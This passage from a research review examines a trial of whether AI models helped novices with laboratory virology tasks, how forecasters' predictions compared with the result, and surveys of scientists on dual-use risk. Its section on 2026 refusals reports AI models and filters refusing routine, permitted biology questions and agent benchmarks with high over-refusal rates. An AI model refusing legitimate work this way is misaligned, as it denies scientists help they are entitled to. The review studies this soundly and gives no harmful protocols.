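| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if AI had no effect. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, and this difference was significant. This is some evidence that AI helped with growing cells, but the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one result could have reached significance by chance.

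The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than it seems because people who reach a late step have usually completed the earlier ones, so a few people who get further can put their group ahead at many steps.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore lower a novice's chance of success by about a quarter, or more than double it. For the whole core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The AI group completed the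 sequence slightly less often, but the estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from the individual tasks. The range in Active Site's summary, 0.69 to 2.4, matches the interval for the core sequence, not the one for a typical task.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, rising to 73% if AI had tripled the odds.

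The trial gives more information about the absolute gain. A standard 95% interval calculated from the counts puts the effect of AI between about 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better. That range allows for an increase from 6% to 12%, but not the increase from 12% to 27% that the median forecasts implied. Righetti's AI scenario also assumed a larger gain, with an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates making a virus as complex as influenza. The models of mid-2025 probably could not provide that gain, since they didn't produce one so large even on easier tasks.

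The result also bears on the institute's earlier survey, in which the median expert thought the risk of an epidemic would be five times the baseline if a model matched top virologists on the VCT. A model had done that, but novices who used it did not do measurably better at the full sequence. If the experts raised their forecasts mainly because they expected such a model to turn novices into capable virologists, they raised them too much. The trial is not evidence against forecasts based on the model's help to trained scientists, or on the better models that would follow.

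### How far off the forecasts were

Parry and colleagues asked each person to predict the share of each group that would complete the three core tasks.

| Respondents | Internet alone (median) | Internet and AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians for the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

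For the internet group, the superforecasters were almost exactly right, and the overall median of 12% was reasonable. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed in about one trial in eleven. The forecasts for the AI group were much worse. If the true rate were 16%, the superforecasters' median, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in only about one trial in 280. If it were 27%, that would happen in about one trial in a million.

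Dropouts do not explain the low success rates either. The trial counted them as failures, but even if all nine successful participants were among the 128 who attended regularly, that group's success rate would be only about 7%.

The trial's designers made a larger error than the median forecaster. To calculate how many participants they needed, they assumed success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Although they had consulted experts and run pilot tests, the work was much harder for novices than they expected. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, so part of the error may have little to do with biology or AI.

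The virologists overestimated the novices most, perhaps because people who have mastered a skill forget how hard it was to learn. But their median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would make success twice as likely. The trial's statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the same sequence. The interval around that estimate is wide and also includes the superforecasters' ratio, so the result doesn't establish that the virologists predicted AI's relative effect more accurately. It does show that their main error was overestimating how often novices would succeed, with or without AI.

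### Whether superforecasters were really better

Parry and colleagues found that the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least. They acknowledge that the groups were small and the result noisy. Their tests compare the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined:

| Comparison of medians | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
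|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | 30% v 10%, p = 0.179 | 40% v 20%, p = 0.065 |
| Superforecasters against all experts | 8.2% v 20%, p = 0.727 | 16.2% v 40%, p = 0.239 |

None of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that virologists gave higher forecasts than everyone else is a little stronger than the evidence that superforecasters gave lower ones. The tests are t-tests, which are not ideal for these data because they compare averages, so a few very high or low answers can affect the results even when the medians are far apart.

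Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same respondents to see how much a result depends on who happened to take part. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters gave the lowest medians for both groups of novices, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking is robust. That seems too strong, because up to a quarter of the samples may have given a different order, and a bootstrap tends to reproduce the original sample's order.

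A wider set of twelve questions about the trial provides better evidence. Parry and colleagues ranked respondents by their scores on these questions, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of no virologists being in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. The scores also depend on the ranges respondents gave, which superforecasters have more practice at giving, so some of their advantage may come from how they expressed their uncertainty.

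All twelve questions concerned the same trial, in which novices did badly, so anyone inclined to give low numbers would have scored well. The XPT's superforecasters also gave lower forecasts than experts for progress on AI benchmarks, but those forecasts were less accurate than the experts'. One trial can't show whether superforecasters understood laboratory work better or just tend to give lower forecasts.

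### What the result did to forecasts of an outbreak

The same 77 people also forecast the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The 15 who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full sample. Half of those 15 gave answers between 0.01% and about 0.7%, so even this group disagreed widely about the risk.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 (40%) lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The institute wrote in its summary that "most forecasters" revised their predictions down slightly, but fewer than half did. Still, nearly three times as many lowered their forecast as raised it, which would be unlikely if the changes were random.

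The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. According to a footnote, the 0.3% is the first-round median of the 65 people who answered twice, so people leaving the survey doesn't explain the fall. The same footnote implies that the first-round median for all 77 people was 0.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.3% given for the full sample in the main text. If 0.2% is right, comparing everyone in the first round with everyone in the second would show no fall.

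Seeing each other's predictions, as well as the trial result, may have led people to change their forecasts. Their second forecasts were much closer together than their first. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus, but some people may only have moved towards the group, as can happen in a Delphi panel.

Respondents lowered their estimates of an outbreak much less than their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus. The smaller revision is easy to defend because the trial tested novices with mid-2025 models, while the outbreak question covers attacks by trained scientists and states, laboratory accidents, and whatever models exist in 2028.

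### Forecasts for later trials

Parry and colleagues also asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of an outbreak was 0.3% if only 5% of participants succeeded, 0.7% if 5% of the internet group and 25% of the AI group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. Respondents therefore expected the risk to rise with laboratory success, but much less than proportionally. This makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk and still face other obstacles after the laboratory work.

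These answers don't fit well with the earlier ones. Before learning the results, respondents gave median forecasts of 27% for the AI group's success rate and 0.3% for the risk of an outbreak. When the institute told them to assume a similar success rate, 25%, in 2026, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. The medians may come from different people, and a jump from 5% to 25% in one year would suggest that AI was improving quickly. But it also seems likely that many respondents had not connected laboratory success with outbreaks until they read a question that linked the two.

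After learning the results, respondents predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030. The narrow 2026 range shows only that respondents agreed on a central estimate. If the true success rate were 7%, a group of 77 could easily produce two to ten successes, or about 3% to 13%. A repeat of the same size would reveal a jump to 25% but could not reliably distinguish the 7% forecast for 2026 from the 11% forecast for 2030.

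Nobody appears to have published such a repeat, though Active Site has said it intends to run the trial again. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Righetti argues for running such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He thinks the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can run them well, not money.

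### What the null result says about late 2026

The best evidence that later models might do better comes from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which reanalysed the trial. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the researchers read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Before the reanalysis, most of the failures could have been blamed on the participants' lack of practical skill.

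The reanalysis focused on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right materials before doing any laboratory work. A computer can in principle make this choice, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had also requested several extra items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, rather than the 21% based on the original count.

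The people who chose correctly may also have been more able, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. Even among these 29, more than half failed. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so better advice on this task alone could not have raised completion of the core sequence above 18%. The reanalysis shows that the models' mistakes were one obstacle among several. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift.

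*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect among novices working only at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Participants in the laboratory trial had models that could answer difficult questions, but they also had to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and heavier users did no better at growing cells.

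Some of these problems may shrink as people get used to AI. Righetti suggests in the METR post that trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because participants are slow to learn to use them and others take months to build useful tools around a new model. He also stresses that nobody yet knows whether trials underestimate or overestimate the real effect. A trial that supplies the laboratory, the materials and steady pay for eight weeks removes obstacles that a real novice would face.

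AI companies have become more cautious about their newest models. R&D World reports that Anthropic places Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, in a category for models that could make biological or chemical weapons easier to build for someone with a basic technical background. This classification is the company's judgement about potential danger and doesn't measure how novices perform with the model. The public version also has extra safeguards in biology, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so a novice might get less help from it than the model is capable of giving.

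There is also evidence that AI still struggles with parts of laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments and asked them to decide what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next experiment. Choosing experiments is harder and more open-ended than following an established method, so these results are weak evidence of how well the same models would guide a novice. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that covers work closer to hands-on experiments, though by trained researchers. The report found that AI was helping them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

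The null result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a large advantage, but it is weak evidence about late-2026 models. The 7% forecast implies that a year of progress would make almost no difference. That looks too low if the newer models no longer give the wrong advice that held participants back, though the remaining practical difficulties could still keep the increase small. Forecasters in this field have underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, by years, and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

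Even a well-run repeat would leave out biologists with doctorates, who account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. Righetti says in the METR post that the trial directly addressed only the threat from novices. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts with new and dangerous work would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define, and the research would need stricter oversight.

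## What virologists and other life scientists say

The virologists Walsh and Gronvall interviewed in 2024 mostly thought that the benefits and risks of AI in their field were still to come, and many doubted that AI could design worse pathogens than nature does. Interviews and surveys like theirs record scientists' reasons and working habits, which a forecast such as 0.3% does not. But two of the three main studies predate ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of what life scientists think of the refusals and identity checks they now meet when using AI.

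### Twenty interviews in 2024

Walsh and Gronvall approached 84 people. They found 75 by looking up who had written papers on virology policy, and the other nine through recommendations and university websites. Fifty-four never replied, three agreed to take part but then stopped answering, and six declined because they had no time or thought they knew too little about AI. Walsh and Gronvall interviewed the other 21 but excluded one interview, with an epidemiologist who had little hands-on experience of virology. The remaining 20 people worked at 17 American institutions, and 19 were academic virologists.

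This recruitment method favoured people interested in regulation. In 2023 many virologists had objected when a federal advisory board proposed extending government review to more of their research, and some complained that the board lacked expertise in virology. Gronvall co-wrote a paper in that dispute. The interviewees may therefore have been warier of new rules than virologists who never write about policy. Yet very few interviewees showed much understanding of the current policy debate about AI and biology, and colleagues with no interest in policy probably knew less.

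The interviewees expected AI to improve their understanding of how biological molecules work and how diseases spread, and to save time on ordinary tasks such as analysing large datasets, summarising papers and writing code. When Walsh and Gronvall asked about risks, some mentioned dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate biological research whose results others could misuse to cause serious harm. Interviewees also worried about faked data, wrong answers from systems whose workings nobody can inspect, and a loss of public trust in science. A few feared that young scientists who rely on AI would not learn to work out why an experiment had failed, the skill that the VCT measures.

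Many doubted that AI could help anyone design a more dangerous pathogen. Some argued that nature is already the best at making pathogens more dangerous. This is only partly reassuring, because evolution favours viruses that spread, whether or not they do the harm an attacker wants. A better argument was that scientists themselves can't routinely make pathogens more dangerous, so it is unclear why AI could. AI models learn largely from published research and can't learn from experiments that nobody has done.

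Interviewees also found it hard to see why an attacker would want AI. They said biology can already be very deadly, and is so unpredictable that someone who wanted to hurt people might choose another method. The first point is a reason to doubt that attackers need new pathogens, but not to dismiss AI's help with known ones, which the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario and the laboratory trial were about. The interviewees were even more sceptical about that help, and doubted that chatbots could help novices write detailed experimental plans. A year later, the virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey gave the highest forecasts of any group for novices' success in the laboratory.

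Almost none of the interviewees wanted to ban any category of experiment done only on a computer. Some reasoned that the danger comes from physical experiments, which are already subject to safety and security rules. Those rules constrain scientists at a university, but someone working in secret would ignore them. A few interviewees qualified their answers, saying that researchers who work on certain pathogens should not expect privacy, or that some computer experiments belong in a controlled setting with a limited number of users. Opposing a ban therefore did not mean opposing every safeguard. Walsh and Gronvall list no questions about refusals by AI models or the screening of DNA orders.

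The interviewees agreed most about what evidence would prove a model's abilities. Everyone who was asked said that showing a model can design a new pathogen would require at least some laboratory data. Many also objected that "novel pathogen" is too vague, since it could mean a slight variant of a known virus or a virus that does something no virus has done before. The definition matters because US policy at the time encouraged universities to oversee the development of AI tools that could design novel pathogens.

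The interviewees recognised a problem with demanding laboratory proof. Making a dangerous new virus just to test an AI tool would carry serious risks and have little or no benefit, and other countries might mistake it for weapons research. A government that waited for such evidence before regulating a tool would have to commission the experiment or wait for someone else to do it. Tests on harmless organisms avoid the danger, but someone must then judge how far the results apply to viruses that infect people.

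The interviewees overwhelmingly wanted specialists in virology and AI to help write the rules. They preferred this to reviewing a finished draft, which experts have less chance to change. Many had felt during the COVID-19 pandemic that politicised fear led to calls for overly broad restrictions on their work. They have a personal interest because the rules would apply to them, but they would also know which rules a laboratory could follow. Many thought a single international policy was out of reach and saw more hope for an agreement on which research needs a policy.

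Walsh and Gronvall conclude that virologists generally hold similar opinions on these subjects. Their interviews are weak evidence for that conclusion. They say they did not design the study to measure agreement or disagreement, and they mostly report how common a view was with words such as "often" and "a few".

### How well the 2024 views have aged

Many interviewees expected to change their minds as they learned more about AI and the technology improved. Most did not yet use AI routinely in their research, and some said they "should" use it more. Their doubts often came from wrong or incomplete answers they had received from chatbots that are now more than two years old.

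Scientists use AI much more than they did in 2024, although the figures are rough. BioLiterate Research's *The State of AI in Bio 2026* (2026) surveyed 115 biomedical professionals in the United States, Europe and India, and found that nearly two-thirds use or experiment with AI in their daily work. The report contrasts this with the 35% who called themselves enthusiasts or active advocates in 2024. People can use AI without being enthusiastic about it, so the true rise in use may be smaller.

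The interviewees' doubt about novices looks much weaker today. In the 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI outscored people who had only the internet. They also outscored trained experts on several of the benchmarks, according to Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities. The doubt has held up better in the laboratory, where the trial with mid-2025 models found no significant benefit on the full sequence of tasks.

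Researchers have also produced the kind of evidence the interviewees asked for, in a harmless organism. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *AI Is Now Making New Viruses* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that 16 of 285 candidates worked when the scientists made them, and that the scientists excluded viruses that infect humans from the work. Scientific American points out that the team had posted a first version nearly a year earlier, in September 2025.

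Whether this settles the interviewees' question depends on what "novel" means. The viruses are new and they work, which meets the demand for laboratory data. But Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who specialises in biosecurity, told Scientific American that future models might, with further training, suggest gene sequences that evolution has never found. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) adds that designing a virus that infects bacteria is still many steps short of designing one that infects people. The study also did not test whether AI could make a pathogen worse, which was the interviewees' main doubt. It may still have changed some minds, since a few interviewees said in 2024 that they would ask for less laboratory data once examples of such models began to appear.

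Their views on what AI can do are therefore a poor guide to what virologists think in late 2026. What they said about how to make rules should have lasted better, because wanting to be consulted and disliking vague definitions don't depend on how good the models are. Virologists who now use AI every day, and whose questions it sometimes refuses to answer, may also have stronger opinions about safeguards than anyone had in 2024.

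### Responsibility and practice at one university

A survey of a wider range of life scientists found a large gap between the responsibility they accept for preventing harm and what they do about it. For *Unmet Expectations* (2025), Greene, Relman and Palmer surveyed people at a leading American research university who alter DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They contacted 347 people in January and February 2022, and 183 responded. They discarded 56 responses because the person had finished in under four minutes or failed an attention check, which left 127.

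To keep the survey short, each respondent was randomly assigned one of four versions. Three versions had the same questions about different risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of material from the laboratory, and "information release", meaning the publication of results that someone else then misuses. Respondents said how often they considered the risk in their own laboratory and how often a typical scientist in their field should. This comparison is the study's best feature, because scientists' practice can be checked against their own standard. The last row of the table adds the published counts for faculty and all other respondents.

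| | Accidents | Deliberate misuse | Information release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that considering the risk is unofficially their responsibility | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Had received formal training on the risk | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Considered the risk as often as they thought a typical scientist should | 7 of 25 | 2 of 31 | 8 of 28 |

Respondents felt most responsible for the two risks on which they had the least training. Only two of the 31 who were asked about deliberate misuse thought about it as often as they believed a typical colleague should. Students, postdoctoral researchers and staff most often answered that they never or almost never considered it. Greene and colleagues write in their abstract that respondents came closer to their own standard on accidents than on either of the other risks. The combined counts support this for misuse, but the figures for accidents and information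 release are almost equal, at 28% and 29%.

Some of this neglect may be reasonable. Nearly all the respondents worked at the lower biosafety levels, with only four at the second-highest and none at the highest. Most thought their laboratory could do little or no harm even if they were careless. A person who studies harmless yeast has less reason to think about weapons than someone who grows dangerous viruses. Yet almost all the respondents thought a typical scientist in their field should consider each risk at least once a year, and many did not do so themselves. Career incentives may be part of the reason, since most respondents thought these discourage scientists from considering such risks and only seven thought they encourage it.

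The response rate was far higher than the 3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts. Greene and colleagues argue that the scientists who did not reply were probably less engaged with safety than those who did, so if everyone had replied, the survey would have shown even less attention to risk. That seems likely. But each version of the survey had at most 37 respondents, all from one university, and other institutions have different rules and habits.

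The survey contained no questions about AI, and respondents answered it nine months before ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't show whether biologists would accept refusals, identity checks or limits on access to AI models. It does suggest that safeguards should not depend on scientists noticing possible misuse on their own, because most respondents rarely looked for it and had no training in how to do so. Researchers who have never thought about misuse in their own laboratories may also have little basis for estimating how AI changes the risk elsewhere, even if they are good biologists.

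Respondents also thought the risk of releasing dangerous information was fairly easy to deal with while planning a project and significantly harder when writing up the results. If AI safeguards work the same way, scientists might tolerate a check at the start of a project better than a refusal halfway through an analysis, but this is a guess that a survey could easily test.

### When experienced reviewers rate the same projects

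Some scientists regularly assess the risk of misuse when they review research proposals for universities. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025), 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students rated four real projects, and the reviewers disagreed with one another about as much as the students did.

The four projects came from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams spend a summer engineering organisms. They involved insects that carry disease, ways of escaping the immune system, amino acids outside the standard set, and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Between July and November 2021, participants read a four-to-eight-page summary of each project they chose to assess, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, and rated the project's overall risk from 1 to 5. They also said whether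 they would recommend each of eight precautions, from extra training to stopping the project. Each project had 8 to 11 expert reviewers.

For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. On average, the experts gave lower ratings than the students (2.3 versus 2.9). Most of this gap came from the psilocybin project, which the experts rated 1.8 and the students 3.5. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as misuse of biology. If so, clarifying this in the instructions could have removed much of the difference.

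The experts disagreed even more about the field as a whole. When asked what percentage of current synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern, they gave answers from 3% to 100%, although everyone had the same official definition. The experts' average was close to the students' (46% and 48%), but the experts' answers were significantly more spread out. The experts agreed more on a vaguer question, with 15 of 17 thinking that synthetic biology researchers are at least somewhat too careless.

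Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed about 60% of the time on whether to recommend a given precaution, compared with about 50% if they had tossed coins. For the six milder precautions, such as more monitoring, agreement was only 53%. For changing or stopping the project it was 81%, largely because few experts recommended either.

These percentages simplify what the experts said. The experts chose from four answers, and the researchers counted "seriously consider" as support for a precaution and "doesn't seem necessary but the team could consider it" as opposition. Two experts with nearly the same opinion could therefore count as disagreeing, while an expert who thought a precaution worth seriously considering could count as agreeing with one who thought the project should not go ahead without it.

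Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project, and one of the eight who assessed the psilocybin project, supported stopping it. US universities must review certain research in panels of at least five people. If these experts were typical, a random panel of five would have a 24% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop the insect project, and a 51% chance for the psilocybin project. Whether a panel heard the case for stopping would therefore depend heavily on its members. These figures are imprecise because so few experts assessed each project. A standard 95% interval for the share of experts who would stop the insect project runs from about 3% to 65%, so the chance that a panel has no such member could be from under 1% to about 85%.

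Real reviewers probably disagree less than the students did. The researchers deliberately chose borderline projects, and the competition's rules had already excluded the most dangerous work. Panels can also discuss a project and ask the scientists for more information, which the students could not do. However, structured questions did not seem to help much. The students rated each project before and after working through the government's questions, and their average ratings hardly changed.

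The study found no evidence that the experts agreed with one another more than the students did when rating individual projects, but it had so few experts per project that it could have missed a moderate difference. It also can't show which group was more accurate, because there are no correct ratings to compare theirs with.

The reviewers disagreed so widely that a newspaper or government committee that consulted only one of them could have heard that almost none of synthetic biology is open to serious misuse, or that all of it is. Confidence would not have helped to identify the better judges, since experts and students reported about the same confidence in their ratings. A panel's average is more stable than one person's view, but it can hide disagreement, as it did on this question.

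### Refusals and access checks in 2026

Many life scientists have now encountered AI safeguards directly, when models refused to answer their questions. Most of the evidence is complaints. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher who blogs at bede.im recalls that Anthropic's Claude Opus once refused to explain basic terms used in DNA analysis but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses in the same week.

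In September 2026 he and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked several models about a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor Opus 5 and four open models answered. Quick, who had written the question, gave the best open models 85% and Opus 5 75%. One question graded by one person is a weak test of quality, but the refusal doesn't depend on the grading. It shows how a safeguard could push scientists towards open models, whose developers can neither see nor refuse their requests.

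NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects similar complaints posted by users whose school-level biology questions had triggered Anthropic's filters. The model's notice said the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag routine biology work. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher who asked three models the same vaccine question accepts that safeguards are important but asks whether models could learn to recognise good intentions.

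*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, complains that a filter blocked a question about acidity inside infected cells. The user doesn't object to identity checks, but argues that OpenAI should improve them by accepting evidence such as a university identity card or email address. Other scientists who share this view might accept stricter checks in return for fewer refusals, but a few posts can't show how many there are. People rarely post about a chatbot answering their question, and some of the users quoted by NDTV Profit may not be scientists.

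Tests of the models support the complaints. Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026) tested AI agents built from 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They gave the agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Depending on the combination, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards, so a refusal from one of them is almost no help in judging whether the request was dangerous. Most refusals came from the companies' automatic filters, which blocked the request before the agent began to reason about it.

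SecureBio found a different pattern with its own test, BioTIER. According to *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the overcautious models refused questions close to the boundary with dangerous knowledge, rather than harmless biology in general. SecureBio thinks a clearer definition of the boundary could solve much of the problem. The two tests' results may differ because long research tasks with hidden hazards are harder to judge than single questions. Timing may also explain the difference, since SecureBio saw large changes in the models' behaviour within three months.

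Neither test measured what scientists think of the safeguards. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces the first benchmark with a bioengineer's remark that his daily experience with frontier AI is "one of frustration". The quotation was chosen by LatchBio, which sells software to biologists and would benefit from models that refuse less, but Teran's interviewees had a similar complaint. None of this shows how many biologists meet refusals every week, how much research they lose, or whether they would think the loss worthwhile if it made an epidemic less likely. In the Scale Labs study, refusals do not seem to have held the novices back much, so some safeguards may inconvenience professionals without stopping the people they are meant to stop.

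The surveys of scientists published in 2026 mostly concern topics other than biological risk. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* is about how researchers use AI. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, is about what they want to check and keep under human control, such as the methods and files an agent used. A survey of 150 scientists by Sapio Sciences, which sells electronic laboratory notebooks, covered use and trust. Buntz (2026), in *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*, reports that 45% used public AI tools for work through personal accounts. Sapio did not ask about access checks, but a check that recognises scientists through their employer's account would miss these people.

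Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a plan to control access to certain data on infectious diseases, much as hospitals protect health records, so that nobody can use the data to train an AI to design deadly viruses. The plan would limit who can use some data without forbidding a type of experiment, so it is consistent with the views of the virologists who opposed bans in 2024. As with the open letter on DNA screening, the signatures don't show how many colleagues disagree.

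News articles that gather scientists' opinions have a similar limit. A reporter picks people who are well known, easy to reach or likely to disagree, so the articles are useful for finding the main arguments but not for estimating how many scientists hold each view. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, the synthetic biologist Drew Endy told the *New York Times* in September 2026 that chatbots' net effect on present biological risk was "relatively limited", and that models built specifically for biology could change this. The summary of MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons") states that quite a few scientists think present measures are sufficient. "Quite a few" could mean a small minority or most of the field, and only a sample survey could show which.

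## Where biosecurity experts, superforecasters and working scientists differ

In the 2022 tournament, biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen a hundred times higher than superforecasters did. The way the organisers recruited experts probably explains part of this gap. In two 2025 exercises that asked about smaller epidemics, the groups gave similar answers. Superforecasters came closest to predicting the results of the laboratory trial. Virologists were furthest away, mostly because they overestimated what beginners can do without AI.

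### The answers side by side

The table shows each group's median. An arrow marks the change when respondents assumed more capable AI or, in the trial, when novices had AI as well as the internet.

| Study and question | Superforecasters | Biosecurity and other experts | Virologists | Larger than the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams: catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% | – | Unclear |
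| Williams: extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | – | Probably |
| Forecasting Research Institute: human-caused epidemic in 2028 | Similar to the experts | 0.3% → 1.5% | – | No |
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.1% or less → about 0.6% | 0.2% → 0.6% | – | No |
| Parry and colleagues: novices completing the core tasks (actual result 6.6% → 5.2%) | 8% → 16% | Between the other two groups | 30% → 40% | Suggestive at most |

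Only seven experts answered the final 2022 survey, and a standard 95% interval for the median of seven answers runs from the lowest to the highest. The fourfold difference on catastrophe could therefore be chance. The hundredfold difference on extinction is harder to attribute to chance. If one superforecaster in five also answered 1% or more, seven superforecasters picked at random would have a median that high only about 3% of the time. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, also reports that specialists were more pessimistic in general, most of all about AI.

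In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts differed mostly on the worst outcomes and the more distant future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts their forecasts into annual risks. The superforecasters' forecasts imply that a person currently has a 0.002% chance per year of dying in an engineered pandemic, while the experts' imply 0.0075%. In a later, more dangerous period, the risk roughly doubles under the superforecasters' forecasts but rises sixfold under the experts'.

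The superforecasters' figures for Righetti's review are inferred from the medians he gives for the six experts and for all eleven reviewers. The experts' median baseline was 0.2%, so at most three of them could have answered 0.1% or less. At least six of the eleven reviewers did, so at least three of the five superforecasters must have, which puts the superforecasters' median at 0.1% or less. By the same reasoning, their median for expected deaths must have been at most 2,000 a year at baseline and at least 8,000 with AI, while the experts' median rose from 5,000 to 7,000.

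The superforecasters gave lower baseline estimates but expected AI to make more difference. Their median forecasts for the trial also implied a larger effect: AI would double novices' success, compared with an increase of a third in the virologists' forecasts. Both comparisons involve few people, but they count against describing superforecasters simply as the group that worries less about AI.

Members of each group also disagree widely with one another. For *Anonymous answers*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts and found no consensus on how AI would affect their field. Among Righetti's reviewers, estimates varied far more within each group than between groups.

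### Sceptical virologists and high forecasts

The virologists whom Walsh and Gronvall interviewed in 2024 doubted that chatbots could help novices plan experiments. A year later, 17 virologists gave the highest forecasts of any group for novices in the trial. The two findings are compatible, so they don't show that virologists changed their minds about AI.

These samples were small, and different researchers recruited them in different ways. The interviewees, mostly academics who had written about policy, were judging the chatbots of early 2024, while the survey respondents were judging the models of mid-2025, which were much better at biology.

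The questions also differed. The interviewees mainly discussed what AI could add, whereas a forecast of the trial depended first on how well beginners would do with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to practise. The virologists' median forecast for novices without AI was already 30%. A virologist who believed that determined students can learn cell culture from YouTube, and that a chatbot would help them only a little, would give forecasts much like these.

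The virologists' medians rose by 10 percentage points with AI, slightly more than the superforecasters' 8, so as a group they expected AI to be of some use. Someone would have to ask the same virologists both questions to show whether the remaining tension reflects better models or different people.

### Do worried people go into biosecurity?

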